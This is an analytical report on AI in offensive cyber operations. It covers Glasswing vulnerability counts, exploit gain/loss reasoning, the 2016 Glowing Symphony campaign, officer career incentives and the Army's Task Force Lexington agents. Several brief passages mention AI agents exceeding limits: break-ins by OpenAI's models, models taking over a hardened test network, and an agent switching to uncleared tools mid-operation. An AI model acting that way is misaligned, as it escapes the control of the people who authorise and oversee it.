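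The most detailed figures come from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software before attackers do. According to its running count for open-source software (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2 percent to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, including some that nobody had reviewed, to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had patched 629 of the flaws.

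On 22 May, the equivalent figures were 1,596 reported and 97 patched (Openwall, 2026). Reports then tripled in a little over five months and patches rose more than sixfold, but maintainers had still fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck, and that it has confirmed many flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much less favourable. The firm, which sells data on software flaws, could credit Anthropic with only 442 of the 93,450 entries added to the main public catalogue of flaws so far in 2026, and knew of attackers using only two of them. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used in a vast range of devices, had rejected 19 of 34 published Anthropic reports because they did not consider the problems security flaws.

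VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this count with Anthropic's figures and found that 217 flaws were marked as fixed in the project's public ledger, while 629 had a released patch. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and fixed quietly. This omission matters to intelligence agencies because the systems they want to enter often run commercial software.

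VulnCheck reports that the number of findings Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. It takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. If so, secret flaws, including those behind hoarded exploits, may be becoming public much faster than in RAND's data. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect the timing of those updates, and a duplicate can also be a flaw that was already known when the model found it.

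### Will AI empty the stockpiles?

Chauvin compares searching for flaws by hand with searching with AI. By hand, attackers and defenders each examine a small part of a huge amount of code, so they seldom find the same flaws, and attackers keep most of what they find. AI lets both sides search nearly all of the code. If they use similar models on the same code, they will find many of the same flaws, and defenders can fix the ones attackers were saving.

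Chauvin estimates that Mythos and earlier methods had probably found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code they examined. The estimate is an informed guess and does not cover code that nobody has examined. Chauvin also expects a rough period in 2026 and 2027, because defenders will publish flaws faster than organisations install the patches. Aspen Digital similarly finds that AI has sped up discovery without speeding up repairs.

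AI could make secret exploits less valuable to an intelligence agency while making attacks on known flaws easier. About 4,000 of the flaws published in 2025 had a "critical" rating, but the US government's cybersecurity agency added only around 240 flaws that year to its list of those attackers were known to be using. Chauvin attributes most of the gap to attackers' lack of time, which AI agents would largely remove. An agent could read about a flaw in the morning and use it that afternoon against a navy that updates its servers twice a year.

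Shorter lifetimes also weaken the argument for waiting. Only the loss an operation adds should count against it, and losing an access that would soon disappear anyway adds little. Suppose each of the 20 networks is worth 4 because the unit expects five more years of intelligence from it, at 0.8 a year. If defenders using AI will find the implants within a year, each access is worth only 0.8. The expected loss from the original operation, with the expensive shared exploit, then falls from 17 to 4.2, and the unit should act.

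That reasoning has a limit, because patching a flaw does not remove an implant that is already inside. The navy could install every update and still have someone reading its email. Its defenders would have to search the network for the intruder. AI can help with that too, but the Glasswing figures cover only flaws in code, not how quickly defenders are finding hidden intruders.

### Noisy agents and other people's computers

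The main argument against using agents is that they may be easier to catch. The AI Security Institute could not test this because its test network had no security team. If an agent raises the chance of discovery from 20 to 40 percent, the expected loss rises from 16.1 to 32.2 for a cheap exploit shared by 20 networks, but only from 0.9 to 1.8 for a cheap exploit used on one network. The risk of detection is therefore a strong objection to letting an agent use an agency's best tools on an important network, but a weak objection to letting it use a disposable tool against a target the agency can do without.

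The model's vendor is a separate risk, because an agent that runs on the vendor's computers may leave records there of the target, the commands and the tools. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in 2025 because it could see the group's use of Claude. A government could negotiate better terms than those hackers had, or have the vendor install the model on classified machines, but the records would still be worth stealing wherever they were kept.

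Shared records can undo the benefit of using separate exploits, because they connect operations that have nothing else in common. Suppose using a vendor's system for the fuel operation adds a 1 percent chance of exposing records that cover 200 accesses, each worth 4. That adds 8 to the expected loss of 0.9, leaving the operation barely worthwhile. At 2 percent, the unit should refuse. The Shadow Brokers leak is a reason to take such small probabilities seriously.

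Agencies can avoid the vendor's computers by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves. Aspen Digital describes these models and their supporting software as approaching parity with closed ones from companies such as Anthropic. Agencies would then have to protect the records themselves, and the NSA failed to protect its own tools in 2016.

Cheap exploits also have to be reliable. A faulty one can crash the target server and prompt a technician to investigate. Anthropic needed outside firms to reproduce the flaws its models reported, and by November those firms had checked only about a sixth of them. An intelligence agency would need similar checks by people with security clearances, and may find that testing becomes the expensive part. If it had 20 exploits, it might also have to decide separately for each one whether to tell the software's maker.

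An agent that changes tools partway through an operation undermines the gain/loss assessment as well as the legal review. If the exploit for the fuel server fails, an agent with access to the agency's whole collection might try another, which could be the agency's only way into a foreign ministry. A commander can prevent this by limiting the agent to tools that officials have cleared for that target and tools it builds during the operation. But even a tool the agent builds may rely on a flaw that another office is already using, and the agent would have no way to check.

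## What slowed the 2016 operation against Islamic State's media network?

Operation Glowing Symphony was a 2016 attack on Islamic State's propaganda network, which Cyber Command planned after the defence secretary demanded a stronger online campaign against the group. Cyber Command took more than seven months from that demand to produce a plan, and approval took another eight weeks. Other agencies' objections delayed the start and changed the plan, but redactions make it unclear how much of the eight weeks was due to them.

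Few secret cyber operations have left such a full public record. The National Security Archive used freedom of information law to obtain planning papers, orders and US Cyber Command's reviews of its own work. The summary published with the last batch, *USCYBERCOM After Action Assessments Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (2020), lists problems with synchronisation, deconfliction and coordination between agencies.

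### From a demand to a plan

Defense Secretary Ash Carter and General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited Cyber Command on 27 January 2016 to press for more action, according to Nextgov's *Carter calls on Cybercom to intensify online push against ISIS* (2016). Engadget's *The Pentagon is developing cyber warfare tools to fight ISIS* (2016), citing The Washington Post, reports that the command lacked the tools and the right people for the job.

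In May the military set up Joint Task Force Ares under Lieutenant General Edward Cardon, then head of the Army's cyber headquarters. Lieutenant General Paul Nakasone took over in October, before the operation began. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) traces the task force's orders to develop malware and other tools to damage or destroy Islamic State's networks, computers and phones. It also had to coordinate with the commands fighting on the ground and with an intelligence organisation whose name is blacked out in the orders.

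A planning briefing, *Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY Overview*, divides the propaganda network's work into four jobs: making material, publishing it, spreading it and keeping it in circulation. According to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*, operators obtained the login details of administrator accounts at hosting sites, deleted files such as battlefield videos, and changed the passwords to lock the propagandists out. The Washington Times (2017) quotes a remark that this "didn't require exquisite tools". The operation therefore probably put few valuable exploits at risk. The agencies stood to lose mainly the intelligence they were collecting from the same accounts.

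### Eight weeks of approvals

The plan was ready to go to other agencies on 12 September. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, planners then sent it to those agencies, briefed the State Department and the Pentagon's policy staff by video, and held a conference with the main participants. A targeting board confirmed that Islamic State was a valid military target, and the package then went to the Justice Department.

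Each mission needed an intelligence gain/loss assessment, a political-military assessment, a legal review and a concept of operations. Planners also had to deconflict targets under an agreement between the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies that predated Cyber Command. The command's staff found the informal meetings and briefings "extremely in-depth and time consuming", and worried about having to repeat them for every action within an operation. The offices that wrote the political-military assessments struggled to meet their deadlines. Planners expected no collateral effects, but the operation still needed further approval for a reason that is blacked out.

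At the end of this round, at least one agency formally objected, or "non-concurred". Admiral Michael Rogers, who then led both Cyber Command and the NSA, could not settle all the objections with the other agencies' leaders, so he took them to Carter. Cabinet deputies and then cabinet members met to resolve the objections. They adjusted the plan, and Carter approved the new version.

The released text doesn't say who objected or why. The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal* names the FBI and the CIA as objectors, relying on earlier reporting by The Washington Post. In *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020), former officials said the agencies disagreed about the operation's scope, not whether to go ahead. One called part of the argument "a classic debate of collect vs destroy".

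### Servers in other people's countries

The hosting sites were in about 35 countries, many of them American allies. According to The Hill, officials argued in the White House Situation Room over whether to warn those governments. The heads of the CIA and FBI, the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of State thought acting without notice could damage relationships. Carter, Dunford and Rogers feared a warning would leak and give the propagandists time to move their files.

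The FBI and the intelligence agencies depend on foreign partners for help with their own cases, and some intelligence officials thought the operation could jeopardize that help, according to *How the Pentagon's cyber offensive against ISIS could shape the future* (2017). A former official asked reporters to imagine how Americans would react if an ally carried out a similar operation on servers in the United States. Volz reports that the cabinet-level argument focused particularly on Germany.

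PPD-20 and its rule on foreign governments' consent were still in force. Redactions hide the name of the presidential authority Cyber Command used, so it is unclear how officials dealt with that rule.

The government eventually notified 15 countries and acted in about a third of them, so most of the 35 countries saw no American action. Public accounts do not establish how much of that reduction was due to the objections. SC Magazine's *Pentagon removed online ISIS propaganda in secret Operation Glowing Symphony* noted at the time that the Trump administration had inherited the dispute, and the Pentagon and the State Department were still arguing about third countries in 2022.

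### Which delays have a known cause?

Most of the dates below come from Martelle's timeline of the released papers. The details about deconfliction and the checklist are from after-action slides that U.S. Cyber Command (2016) prepared on 22 November.

| Date | Event | Delay and its cause |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2016 | Carter and Dunford press the command to do more | Preparation: too few tools and the wrong mix of people, according to press reports |
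| 5 May | Orders create Joint Task Force Ares | Preparation continues |
| 12 September | Concept of operations | Interagency review of the plan follows |
| 3 and 6 October | Planners submit material for deconfliction | Interagency: the procedures were "too immature" |
| 4 November | Agreed plan for notifications | Interagency: dispute over third countries |
| 8 November | Authorisation | Interagency: time spent settling objections; length unknown |
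| 9 November | Operation order | Preparation: participants had an outdated checklist |
| By 14 November | Strikes under way | Cannot be assigned: the planned start date is blacked out |
| 15 December | 30-day assessment | |
| July 2017 | Command extends the operation | |

The notification plan came only four days before the authorisation, which suggests that the dispute over third countries was among the last to be settled. Preparation and coordination overlapped, and any plan of this size would have needed some review, so not all eight weeks should be counted as delay.

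The released text does not link any specific delay to breaking into the group's accounts, but operators lost time during the strikes troubleshooting a process whose name is redacted. Coordination problems are much easier to find. CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains in its mission* quotes a briefing that called target vetting "lengthy and difficult". The Defense Post reports that the task force faced another round of vetting and deconfliction even after the military command responsible for a target had agreed to it.

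In the body of its 30-day assessment, Cyber Command wrote that officials had resolved the objections while preserving the operation's timing and tempo. But in an appendix, it wrote that the time spent negotiating had prevented it from doing something "as originally designed". The description of what it could not do is blacked out.

Cyber Command meant to coordinate the strikes with the assault on the Iraqi city of Mosul, but they may have started too late. The assault began in October, weeks before the authorisation. The redacted words could equally concern a type of target or a country that the cabinet removed from the plan. Volz could not determine how long the delay lasted or how much it mattered.

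### Thirty days of strikes

Carter's approval gave the command an initial strike window of 30 days. A checklist from 7 November called for routine updates every six hours. It called for earlier updates if participants disagreed, the mission changed or another part of the military asked them to stop. Officials had approved a campaign in advance but kept several ways to interrupt it.

By 14 November, U.S. Cyber Command (2016) had graded the execution green, its mark for success, with one indicator amber. These grades measured only how well the command had carried out its tasks. Staff were still collecting the intelligence they needed to judge the effect on Islamic State.

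The 30-day assessment also graded the execution green. It concluded that the operation had hit only approved targets and had "imposed time and resource costs" on the group. The intelligence agencies agreed that the operation had disrupted the group's media work. But Cyber Command admitted that the full impact was hard to assess and the lasting effect was not yet clear.

The operation also brought in more data than the command could handle. Planners had expected to copy files from the servers but had not arranged enough storage or clear rules for using the material. Inexperience explains some of the delay. Martelle told C4ISRNET (*What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation*, 2020) that the command had developed many of its procedures in theory and was now trying them for the first time.

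A heavily redacted passage describes an adversary that may have "exploited" an opportunity connected with the operation. CyberScoop reads this as a risk that Islamic State would discover a hacking capability. Martelle suggested to Marks, in *Here's the inside story of Cyber Command's campaign to hack ISIS*, that another country may instead have been on the same networks, watching the Americans. Cyber Command concluded that it would be unwise to risk more sophisticated capabilities unnecessarily in later operations. This is rare written evidence that the command itself, not just the intelligence agencies, worried about exposure.

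### Carter's complaint

After leaving office, Carter wrote in *A Lasting Defeat* that he was "largely disappointed" in Cyber Command's work against Islamic State. He complained that it "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques". When it did produce something useful, the intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use because it would interfere with collection. He wrote that he would have understood this if the agencies had been supplying a steady stream of intelligence the military could act on, but they were not. He also thought the State Department could not resolve the diplomatic problems.

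Carter was in a position to know, since the objections to Glowing Symphony came to him. But he was also defending his own record in a war he had helped to run, and he gave no examples. The former officials in Volz's account support his claim that some agencies put collection first. The declassified text neither confirms nor disproves that claim, because it does not include the reasons for the objections.

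Even if Carter was right about the intelligence agencies, faster approval would not have solved his first problem. *U.S. Cyberweapons, Used Against Iran and North Korea, Are a Disappointment* cites several former officials who said Rogers's two organisations were too focused on traditional espionage and on sophisticated attacks against an adversary's facilities. As a result, they had little ready for deleting videos from rented servers.

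Some of the limits also came from Carter's own department. *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, written after he had left, reported that U.S. Cyber Command could do only a limited amount against Islamic State unless the defence secretary's office made significant policy changes. The command also acknowledged that its plan for keeping others informed had worked during the preparation but "waned during execution", which was unlikely to reassure agencies that were already worried.

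### The case for watching

The Congressional Research Service noted that hacking prominent Islamic State members' accounts, instead of shutting them down, could reveal where they were. Martelle describes the case of Junaid Hussain, an Islamic State hacker killed by an American drone. According to conflicting reports, Hussain gave away his location when he either clicked on a malicious link or had his messages compromised. If officials had closed his accounts beforehand, they might have lost that chance to locate him.

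American and British agencies had argued about the same trade-off in 2010 over Inspire, a jihadist magazine. The Pentagon wanted to sabotage it, as emptywheel's *CYBERCOM versus NSA* (2016) recounts.

Carter argued at the time that disruption could also produce intelligence, because it might push Islamic State onto older technology that was easier to intercept, according to Fox News' *US cyberattacks can expose Islamic State communications*. A later operation gives this some support. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition's forces, described using space and cyber capabilities to deny the group its main command post. Its leaders moved to their back-up posts, which revealed the posts' locations, and the coalition bombed them. The disruption helped in that case because the coalition was ready to strike as soon as the leaders moved, whereas a propagandist who opens a new account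 somewhere else may disappear from view.

### Was it a success?

Officers involved in the campaign thought the operation was effective. Nakasone told senators in May 2017 that the military had "done much better" over the previous six months (Boland, 2017, *Lt. Gen. Nakasone*). General Raymond Thomas of Special Operations Command said the task force had contributed to "devastating effects on the adversary", though he was also describing the work of special forces, intelligence agencies and foreign partners. In an article excerpted by Daily Alert, three officers who had served in the task force later listed results that included missing files and Islamic State members quarrelling over doctrine.

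Some intelligence officials thought the operation's effect lasted about a month, until the group changed servers and restored its old material, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, citing The Washington Post. A defence official told the Post that Cyber Command tended to count a temporary disruption as success, while the analysts wanted proof of an enduring effect.

There is some outside evidence that the operation had an effect. Audrey Alexander of George Washington University tracked English-language extremist activity on Twitter from February 2016 to April 2017. Activity fell overall but recovered after each drop until November 2016, when it dropped markedly and did not recover. Martelle notes that this drop coincided with Glowing Symphony. But Islamic State was also losing territory and many of its media workers to coalition attacks. Evan Kohlmann of the security firm Flashpoint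 told the Post that one would expect less propaganda even without a cyber campaign.

### How much carries over to operations now?

Glowing Symphony is a poor guide to how long approval takes today. It took place under PPD-20. Frustration with that process helped persuade the Trump administration to replace the rules in 2018, current and former officials told Volz. Major General Dennis Crall, a Pentagon cyber adviser, said in January 2020 that commanders now followed a process that defaulted toward action, C4ISRNET reported. The command has also had years of practice with procedures it first tested in 2016.

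Islamic State was also an unusual target. The United States was openly at war with it, and it had no government to lodge a protest and far fewer means than a state to trace the intruders. Even so, *US, Coalition Forces Used Cyberattacks to Hunt Down ISIS Command Posts* (2018) reports that Townsend's command-post operation took about three weeks, partly because some of the capabilities needed approval from national leaders and coalition partners. Townsend thought that was too slow for a war against a more equal opponent.

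The 2018 change made it easier for the Pentagon to overrule objections, but it did much less to remove the reasons for them. An attack on a server in Germany still takes place in another country, and deleting a propagandist's files can still alert someone whom an intelligence agency is watching.

AI agents might have shortened the months of preparation in 2016 and helped to sort the captured files. They would also have been faster to find targets that appeared during an operation, such as a new server where propagandists had restored their videos. That would have made one of the command's complaints more urgent, because its staff wanted a quicker way to settle objections to such targets.

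Cyber Command's 30-day assessment recommended that officials evaluate, write down and test the new procedures for resolving objections "before considering further delegation of authority".

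## Do careers in these organisations punish visible failure more than missed chances?

Officers in cyber units probably do have more to lose from a failed operation than from one they never approve, but no public evidence shows that this decides what they approve. Senior officials have complained that the culture across the whole American military punishes failure more than missed chances. People who have written from inside the cyber units mostly blame centralised authority, procedures copied from the NSA, and a promotion system that gives little weight to operations of any kind instead.

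### Why refusing can be safer

Suppose a colonel has delegated authority to approve the attack on the hostile navy's fuel-scheduling server. If the colonel approves it and the navy's technicians find the implant, there is a record of when the operation failed, what was lost and who approved it. If the colonel refuses, the ships get their fuel as usual. The planners' paperwork may stay on file, but nobody can prove that the operation would have worked, so nobody can say what the command missed. Promotion boards judge officers on the record in front of them, so refusing can be better for the colonel even when approving would be better for the command.

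An example with invented numbers illustrates how the colonel's interests can differ from the command's. Suppose the operation has an 80 percent chance of success, which would gain the command 10, and a 20 percent chance of exposure, which would lose it 20. The command gains 4 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) and should go ahead. The colonel might gain only 1 from a success, through a better evaluation, and lose 10 from an exposure, for an average loss of 1.2. The colonel loses nothing by refusing, and so refuses. If a refusal damaged the colonel's record by 2, approving would be the better choice. The argument therefore works only if superiors punish failures and overlook refusals.

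The effect of career risk on refusals is hard to test because outside observers cannot tell whether an officer is protecting a career or the command. A colonel might refuse an operation out of self-interest, but might equally refuse because the implant shares its code with 20 others, which would be sound judgement on the command's behalf.

### One signature for thousands of actions

When people carry out an operation, they share responsibility for a mistake. An operator types the command, a team leader watches, and a colonel approves the plan. When an AI agent chooses each step, the colonel's approval may be the only human decision on record, so the blame for any of those steps falls on the colonel. If the agent keeps a full log, an investigator can also find the exact error more easily than by questioning an operator.

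The risk of a visible failure grows with the number of operations. A colonel who approves 30 intrusions, each with an independent 2 percent chance of going visibly wrong, has a 45 percent chance of at least one such failure. The risks may not be independent, since a flaw in one model could ruin several operations at once. The colonel also cannot count on an agent to stay within its limits, as the break-ins by OpenAI's models showed.

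Agents could also make refusing riskier for an officer's career. Each time an agent stops to ask permission, it creates a timestamped request. A general could later see that 40 requests had expired over a weekend while the colonel's office was closed, and ask why. No public case shows how a promotion board would treat an officer whose agent failed, or one whose agent spent the weekend waiting, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

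### Complaints about the whole military

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told hundreds of generals and admirals on 30 September 2025 that "a blemish-free record is what peacetime leaders covet the most", according to the transcript in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth's Speech to Generals and Admirals*. He called this the worst of all incentives and said that officers in a risk-averse culture "execute not to lose instead of to win".

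Hegseth was in a position to know how the Pentagon treats its officers, but he spoke about the entire force and gave no figures. He was also arguing for his own overhaul of the complaints system. The changes he announced at the same time dealt mostly with inspector-general investigations, discrimination complaints and commanders' freedom to enforce standards.

Hegseth promised that honest mistakes would no longer follow officers for their whole careers. In his memo on the subject, he objects to unproven allegations on personnel records and to several penalties for a single event, according to *What Hegseth's policy memos say about hazing, harassment in the military*, an ABC News report carried by WEIS Radio. Those are disciplinary problems, and it is not clear that fixing them would help an officer who approved an operation that exposed an implant.

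Scott Bethel, an Air Force brigadier general who retired in 2012, later spoke about risk at a cyber warfare event. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD has risk averse culture*, he complained that there was "no reward for risk, there is only reward for success, or contrived success". He was criticising the bureaucracy that handles new ideas and programmes, particularly for cyber defence, but his remark also implies that an officer gets no credit for a sensible risk that fails.

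In testimony in April 2026, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, Katherine Sutton, criticised "rigid processes that buy-down rather than accept risk". She was talking about how the department buys technology and sets requirements for it. Slow purchasing can leave a unit without a tool, but it isn't evidence of whether a commander would dare to use one.

### Accounts from the cyber units

In *The Things that Bedevil U.S. Cyber Power*, Edwards (2025), a Marine cyber officer with 14 years' service, gives the clearest description of missed chances. Edwards recalls working with a Marine information unit in the Indo-Pacific that could detect an intruder and repel the attack, but could not strike back without first reporting through several headquarters to Cyber Command. By the time the marines had finished reporting, the intruder was often gone. Several times they were ready to act and their superiors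 ordered them to hold.

Edwards gives first-hand evidence of delay, but he does not say when the delays happened or how many there were, and he wants units like his to have more authority. He blames a "risk-averse structure", meaning one that keeps decisions at the top, and does not suggest that anyone held back to protect a promotion. The marines' findings ended up in an after-action report, so missed chances can leave a record, but he mentions nobody who had to answer for the delay.

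Schoka (2019), an Army officer at Cyber Command, needed just under two months to get his article, *Cyber Command, the NSA, and Operating in Cyberspace*, past three organisations. He wrote that the command took longer than that to approve actual operations, and elsewhere put the usual delay at "weeks, or even months".

Schoka thought Cyber Command had adopted the NSA's attitude to risk along with its procedures. Reviewers were harder on an operation that used an exploit than on one that logged in with a stolen password, because an exploit is more likely to set off an alarm. They also disliked operations with noticeable effects, such as knocking a server offline, although Cyber Command exists to produce such effects. The NSA had what he called a de facto veto, because the command depended on it for training, office space and intelligence and could not risk a quarrel.

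A commander in that position would be cautious even with no thought of promotion, because the penalty feared in Schoka's account, losing the NSA's help, would fall on the whole command. Schoka was arguing for an end to the dual hat, so he had reason to trace the problem to the NSA, and he wrote only months after the 2018 changes to the approval rules. He does quote one official text that supports the career argument, the 2018 cyber strategy in which the Pentagon promised to move away from a "zero defect" culture. That promise suggests the Pentagon thought it had such a culture.

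*Fish Out of Water* (Lospinoso, 2018) is the only one of these accounts that covers promotion in detail, and it fits poorly with the argument that these careers punish visible failure more than missed chances. An operational commander directed military hackers' missions, while an administrative commander checked their fitness tests and compulsory training. The administrative side wrote all their evaluation reports. Promotion boards gave most weight to evaluations from key administrative jobs, such as commanding an Army company, so an ambitious hacker had to spend a year or two away from operations.

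Under that system, an operation's failure or brilliant success might barely affect a junior officer's evaluation. Even the best hackers could not earn promotion a year early, because few promotion board members could recognise technical skill. This removes much of the reward for taking a risk, but it does not show any special penalty for failure. Lospinoso says that career-minded junior officers were unlikely to push hard against the superiors who rated them. That might discourage a captain from challenging a refusal, but the captain does not approve the operation.

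The approvers are more senior. He says most had come from other branches, and he knew of almost none with deep technical skill. One general told a Senate hearing, "I'm not a technologist, ma'am, I'm a fighter pilot." A commander who cannot judge for himself whether an implant is likely to be found has a reason to ask for another review, regardless of how it affects his career.

Some of this may be changing. Operators might spend three years in a critical job and then have to move to an unrelated one, according to a public summary of the Pentagon's plan to rebuild its cyber force, published by the Senate Armed Services Committee. The plan would offer them long careers in cyber, with incentive pay for mastery. That would keep skilled people in cyber operations and might eventually produce commanders who can judge the risks. It would not by itself reduce the harm a failed operation does to the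 career of the officer who approved it.

### The missing personnel data

A proper test would compare how officers who approved operations that failed, and similar officers who refused, fared at their next promotion boards. No such comparison appears to be public, nor does any survey or inspector-general finding on whether cyber commanders fear for their careers.

The most relevant promotion figures come from the Air Force Personnel Center's *Air Force releases latest field grade officer promotions*, from April 2026. The board selected 240 of the 463 information warfare officers it considered for lieutenant colonel (52 percent), compared with 485 of 1,041 in air operations and special warfare (47 percent). The information warfare category does not separate cyber officers from the others, and the figures do not link promotions to what officers approved or refused.

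Interviews have not established whether these careers punish visible failure more than missed chances. FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, spoke to more than 75 serving and retired officers with command experience in cyber and found that promotion systems often hold back skilled cyber personnel. Like Lospinoso's complaint, this finding is about how much promotion boards value technical skill. A 2014 Army study cited in War on the Rocks found that 41 percent of junior non-commissioned officers did not feel empowered to make decisions, but the study is old and covers the whole Army, and soldiers of that rank do not approve cyber operations.

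The services may not have the records needed to answer this question. In 2022 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined how they retain people with advanced cyber training. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the report, only the Navy tracked its staffing by cyber work role. A service that doesn't know which of its people are doing which cyber job would struggle to trace their later careers.

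### Unready, or obeying orders?

Edwards thinks Cyber Command probably gave the orders to hold because it wanted more experienced operators to assess the intrusion and carry out the response. He disagrees with that judgement, since many of the marines had worked on national missions at Fort Meade, the headquarters of both Cyber Command and the NSA. But a commander who doubted their skill would have had a legitimate reason to wait that had nothing to do with careers.

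Lieutenant General William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting commander, told a House hearing in 2025 that the command had only recently reached "foundational" readiness, according to Roll Call's *Members vexed by Cyber Command turmoil*. At that level, a unit has the basics in place and can go on to demonstrate more specific skills. A War on the Rocks article on readiness adds that official standards count two people as "fully trained and qualified" for each one who can do the mission. People in the most critical roles get that label more than a year before they finish training.

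A reliable AI agent should make commanders more willing to approve operations if they now refuse because their operators are inexperienced. But if they refuse because a failure would end their careers, a better agent would help only to the extent that it made failure less likely, since they would still be answerable for any failed operation they had approved.

Obedience explains even more of what Edwards saw, because the marines had no authority to attack and would have broken orders by striking back. The career argument can apply only to the commanders who could have approved an operation and the officials who could have delegated more authority, since only they had a choice. Edwards writes that fleet commanders often did not know the full extent of their cyber authorities and agreed when asked to hold off. Some of them may have done so because they didn't realise they had a choice, rather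 than to protect their careers.

Orders to stop can also have political reasons. In March 2025 the press reported a halt to offensive cyber operations and planning against Russia during the negotiations over Ukraine, which the Pentagon denied. Representative Don Bacon, the Republican who chaired the House cyber subcommittee, said he had heard that the halt lasted one day and that such pauses were not unusual during talks. An operator who lost an opportunity that day might easily have blamed a timid commander.

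### What costs a commander the job?

President Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who led both Cyber Command and the NSA, on 3 April 2025. The Record's *Haugh fired from leadership of NSA, Cyber Command* reports that he was a little over a year into a traditionally three-year term. The Pentagon's spokesman thanked him for his service and, as CBS News noted, gave no reason. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who had reportedly met the president that week, claimed credit. She objected that Haugh had been picked by General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whom Trump regarded as disloyal.

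Several news organisations reported that Trump had dismissed Haugh at Loomer's insistence, but the government has not confirmed a motive. At the House hearing weeks later, Representative George Whitesides said that Congress had received no detailed justification. No public account blames a failed operation, so the case is not evidence that operational failures end careers. It is also not evidence that Haugh lost the post for being too cautious.

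Haugh's removal could still affect how other officers behave, though it is hard to say in which direction. A general who fears political dismissal might avoid any operation that could embarrass the president, or might approve more operations because this administration has said openly that it wants them. Hartman told the hearing that successful operations had risen by about 25 percent from 2023 to 2024 and were on pace to rise again in 2025. That is the command's own count, but it gives no sign that the removal had brought operations to a halt.

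Sean Cairncross's departure as the White House's national cyber director in November 2026 is even weaker evidence, partly because he was a civilian adviser and did not command a cyber unit. He left days after outages hit air travel and banks, and a person close to the White House told Reuters that he was "fired" (*Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*, 2026). *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) relays other explanations, including that he lacked strong cyber credentials and that the White House wanted a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate.

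The fullest account of the reasons comes from an older case, which counts against the career argument. In October 2016 Carter and James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, recommended that President Obama remove Admiral Rogers as head of the NSA. According to a Washington Post report carried by Valley News, officials had discovered two major thefts of hacking tools by people working in the NSA's main hacking unit, and staff complained that Rogers was aloof and often absent. Carter was also unimpressed by Rogers's handling of Cyber Command's campaign against Islamic State. Clapper mainly wanted a civilian to lead an NSA separate from Cyber Command.

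The thefts were visible, embarrassing failures, and they take up more of the report than the campaign against Islamic State, but poor results from that campaign also counted against Rogers. Carter had personally demanded more attacks, so he noticed when few came. In Edwards's account, by contrast, no defence secretary was checking whether the marines had struck back.

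## What have these units let AI agents do so far?

AI agents search the Pentagon's networks for intruders every day, and people check their work. The US Army is also buying agents that would respond to intruders automatically, and has picked a bid to build others that would attack. There is no public evidence that an American unit has let an AI agent carry out an effects operation on a foreign network. This is weak evidence that none has, because such an operation would be secret and officials choose which parts of this work to describe.

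### Agents on the Army's own network

Army Cyber Command, one of the four service headquarters under US Cyber Command, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents. It started with eight to ten soldiers and civilians. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that they created and trained their first agents in about 45 days.

Each agent gets a job that a person already does. Some write software or organise data, while others examine individual computers or do the work of exploitation analysts, who study how to get into a network and move through it. By August, agents were also doing red-team work, attacking their own side's systems to find weaknesses. At that time, the command had 17 "mission elements" searching the Pentagon's network every day, though it is unclear how many consisted only of agents.

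Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says the task force trains agents to the same standard as people. They first work in a sandbox. When an agent makes a mistake, its human overseers correct and retrain it. Over time, the task force has let agents work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. By October it had also "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). These teams, which defend important military networks, normally consist of people.

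US Army Cyber Command writes down what human operators have learned about working safely on a network, turns this into rules for the agents, and relaxes the rules as the agents improve. Ceder (2026) explains in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board inside the command decides, task by task, whether an agent may work unsupervised.

Eubank said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". He also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. He was describing his own programme, and neither article includes test results or describes how anyone checked the agent's work.

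### Is a daily check a human in the loop?

Eubank told the same October conference that all the work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop". But Ceder also reports that each team of agents checked in with a human team daily. An agent may read thousands of log files between check-ins, so nobody can have approved each step. Daily check-ins fit better with Eubank's August description of people as "in and on the loop", which was reported in a comment published by AFCEA, a defence and technology association.

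Loose supervision is reasonable for an agent that only reads logs, because the worst it can do is miss an intruder or raise a false alarm. Loose supervision would be riskier if the agent could disconnect a server. Eubank said his staff meet every day to decide which risks a person should answer for and which an agent could. In August, people still answered for all of them. "Human-in-the-loop" seems to describe who is responsible for the agents' work more than who approves each action.

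Eubank told DefenseScoop that the task force has also "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models. He mentioned the cost of running them and the lack of rules for governing AI. The Army's agents may therefore be much less capable than the models that took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network. If so, Task Force Lexington is better evidence of how the Army treats weaker agents than of what it would let the strongest ones do.

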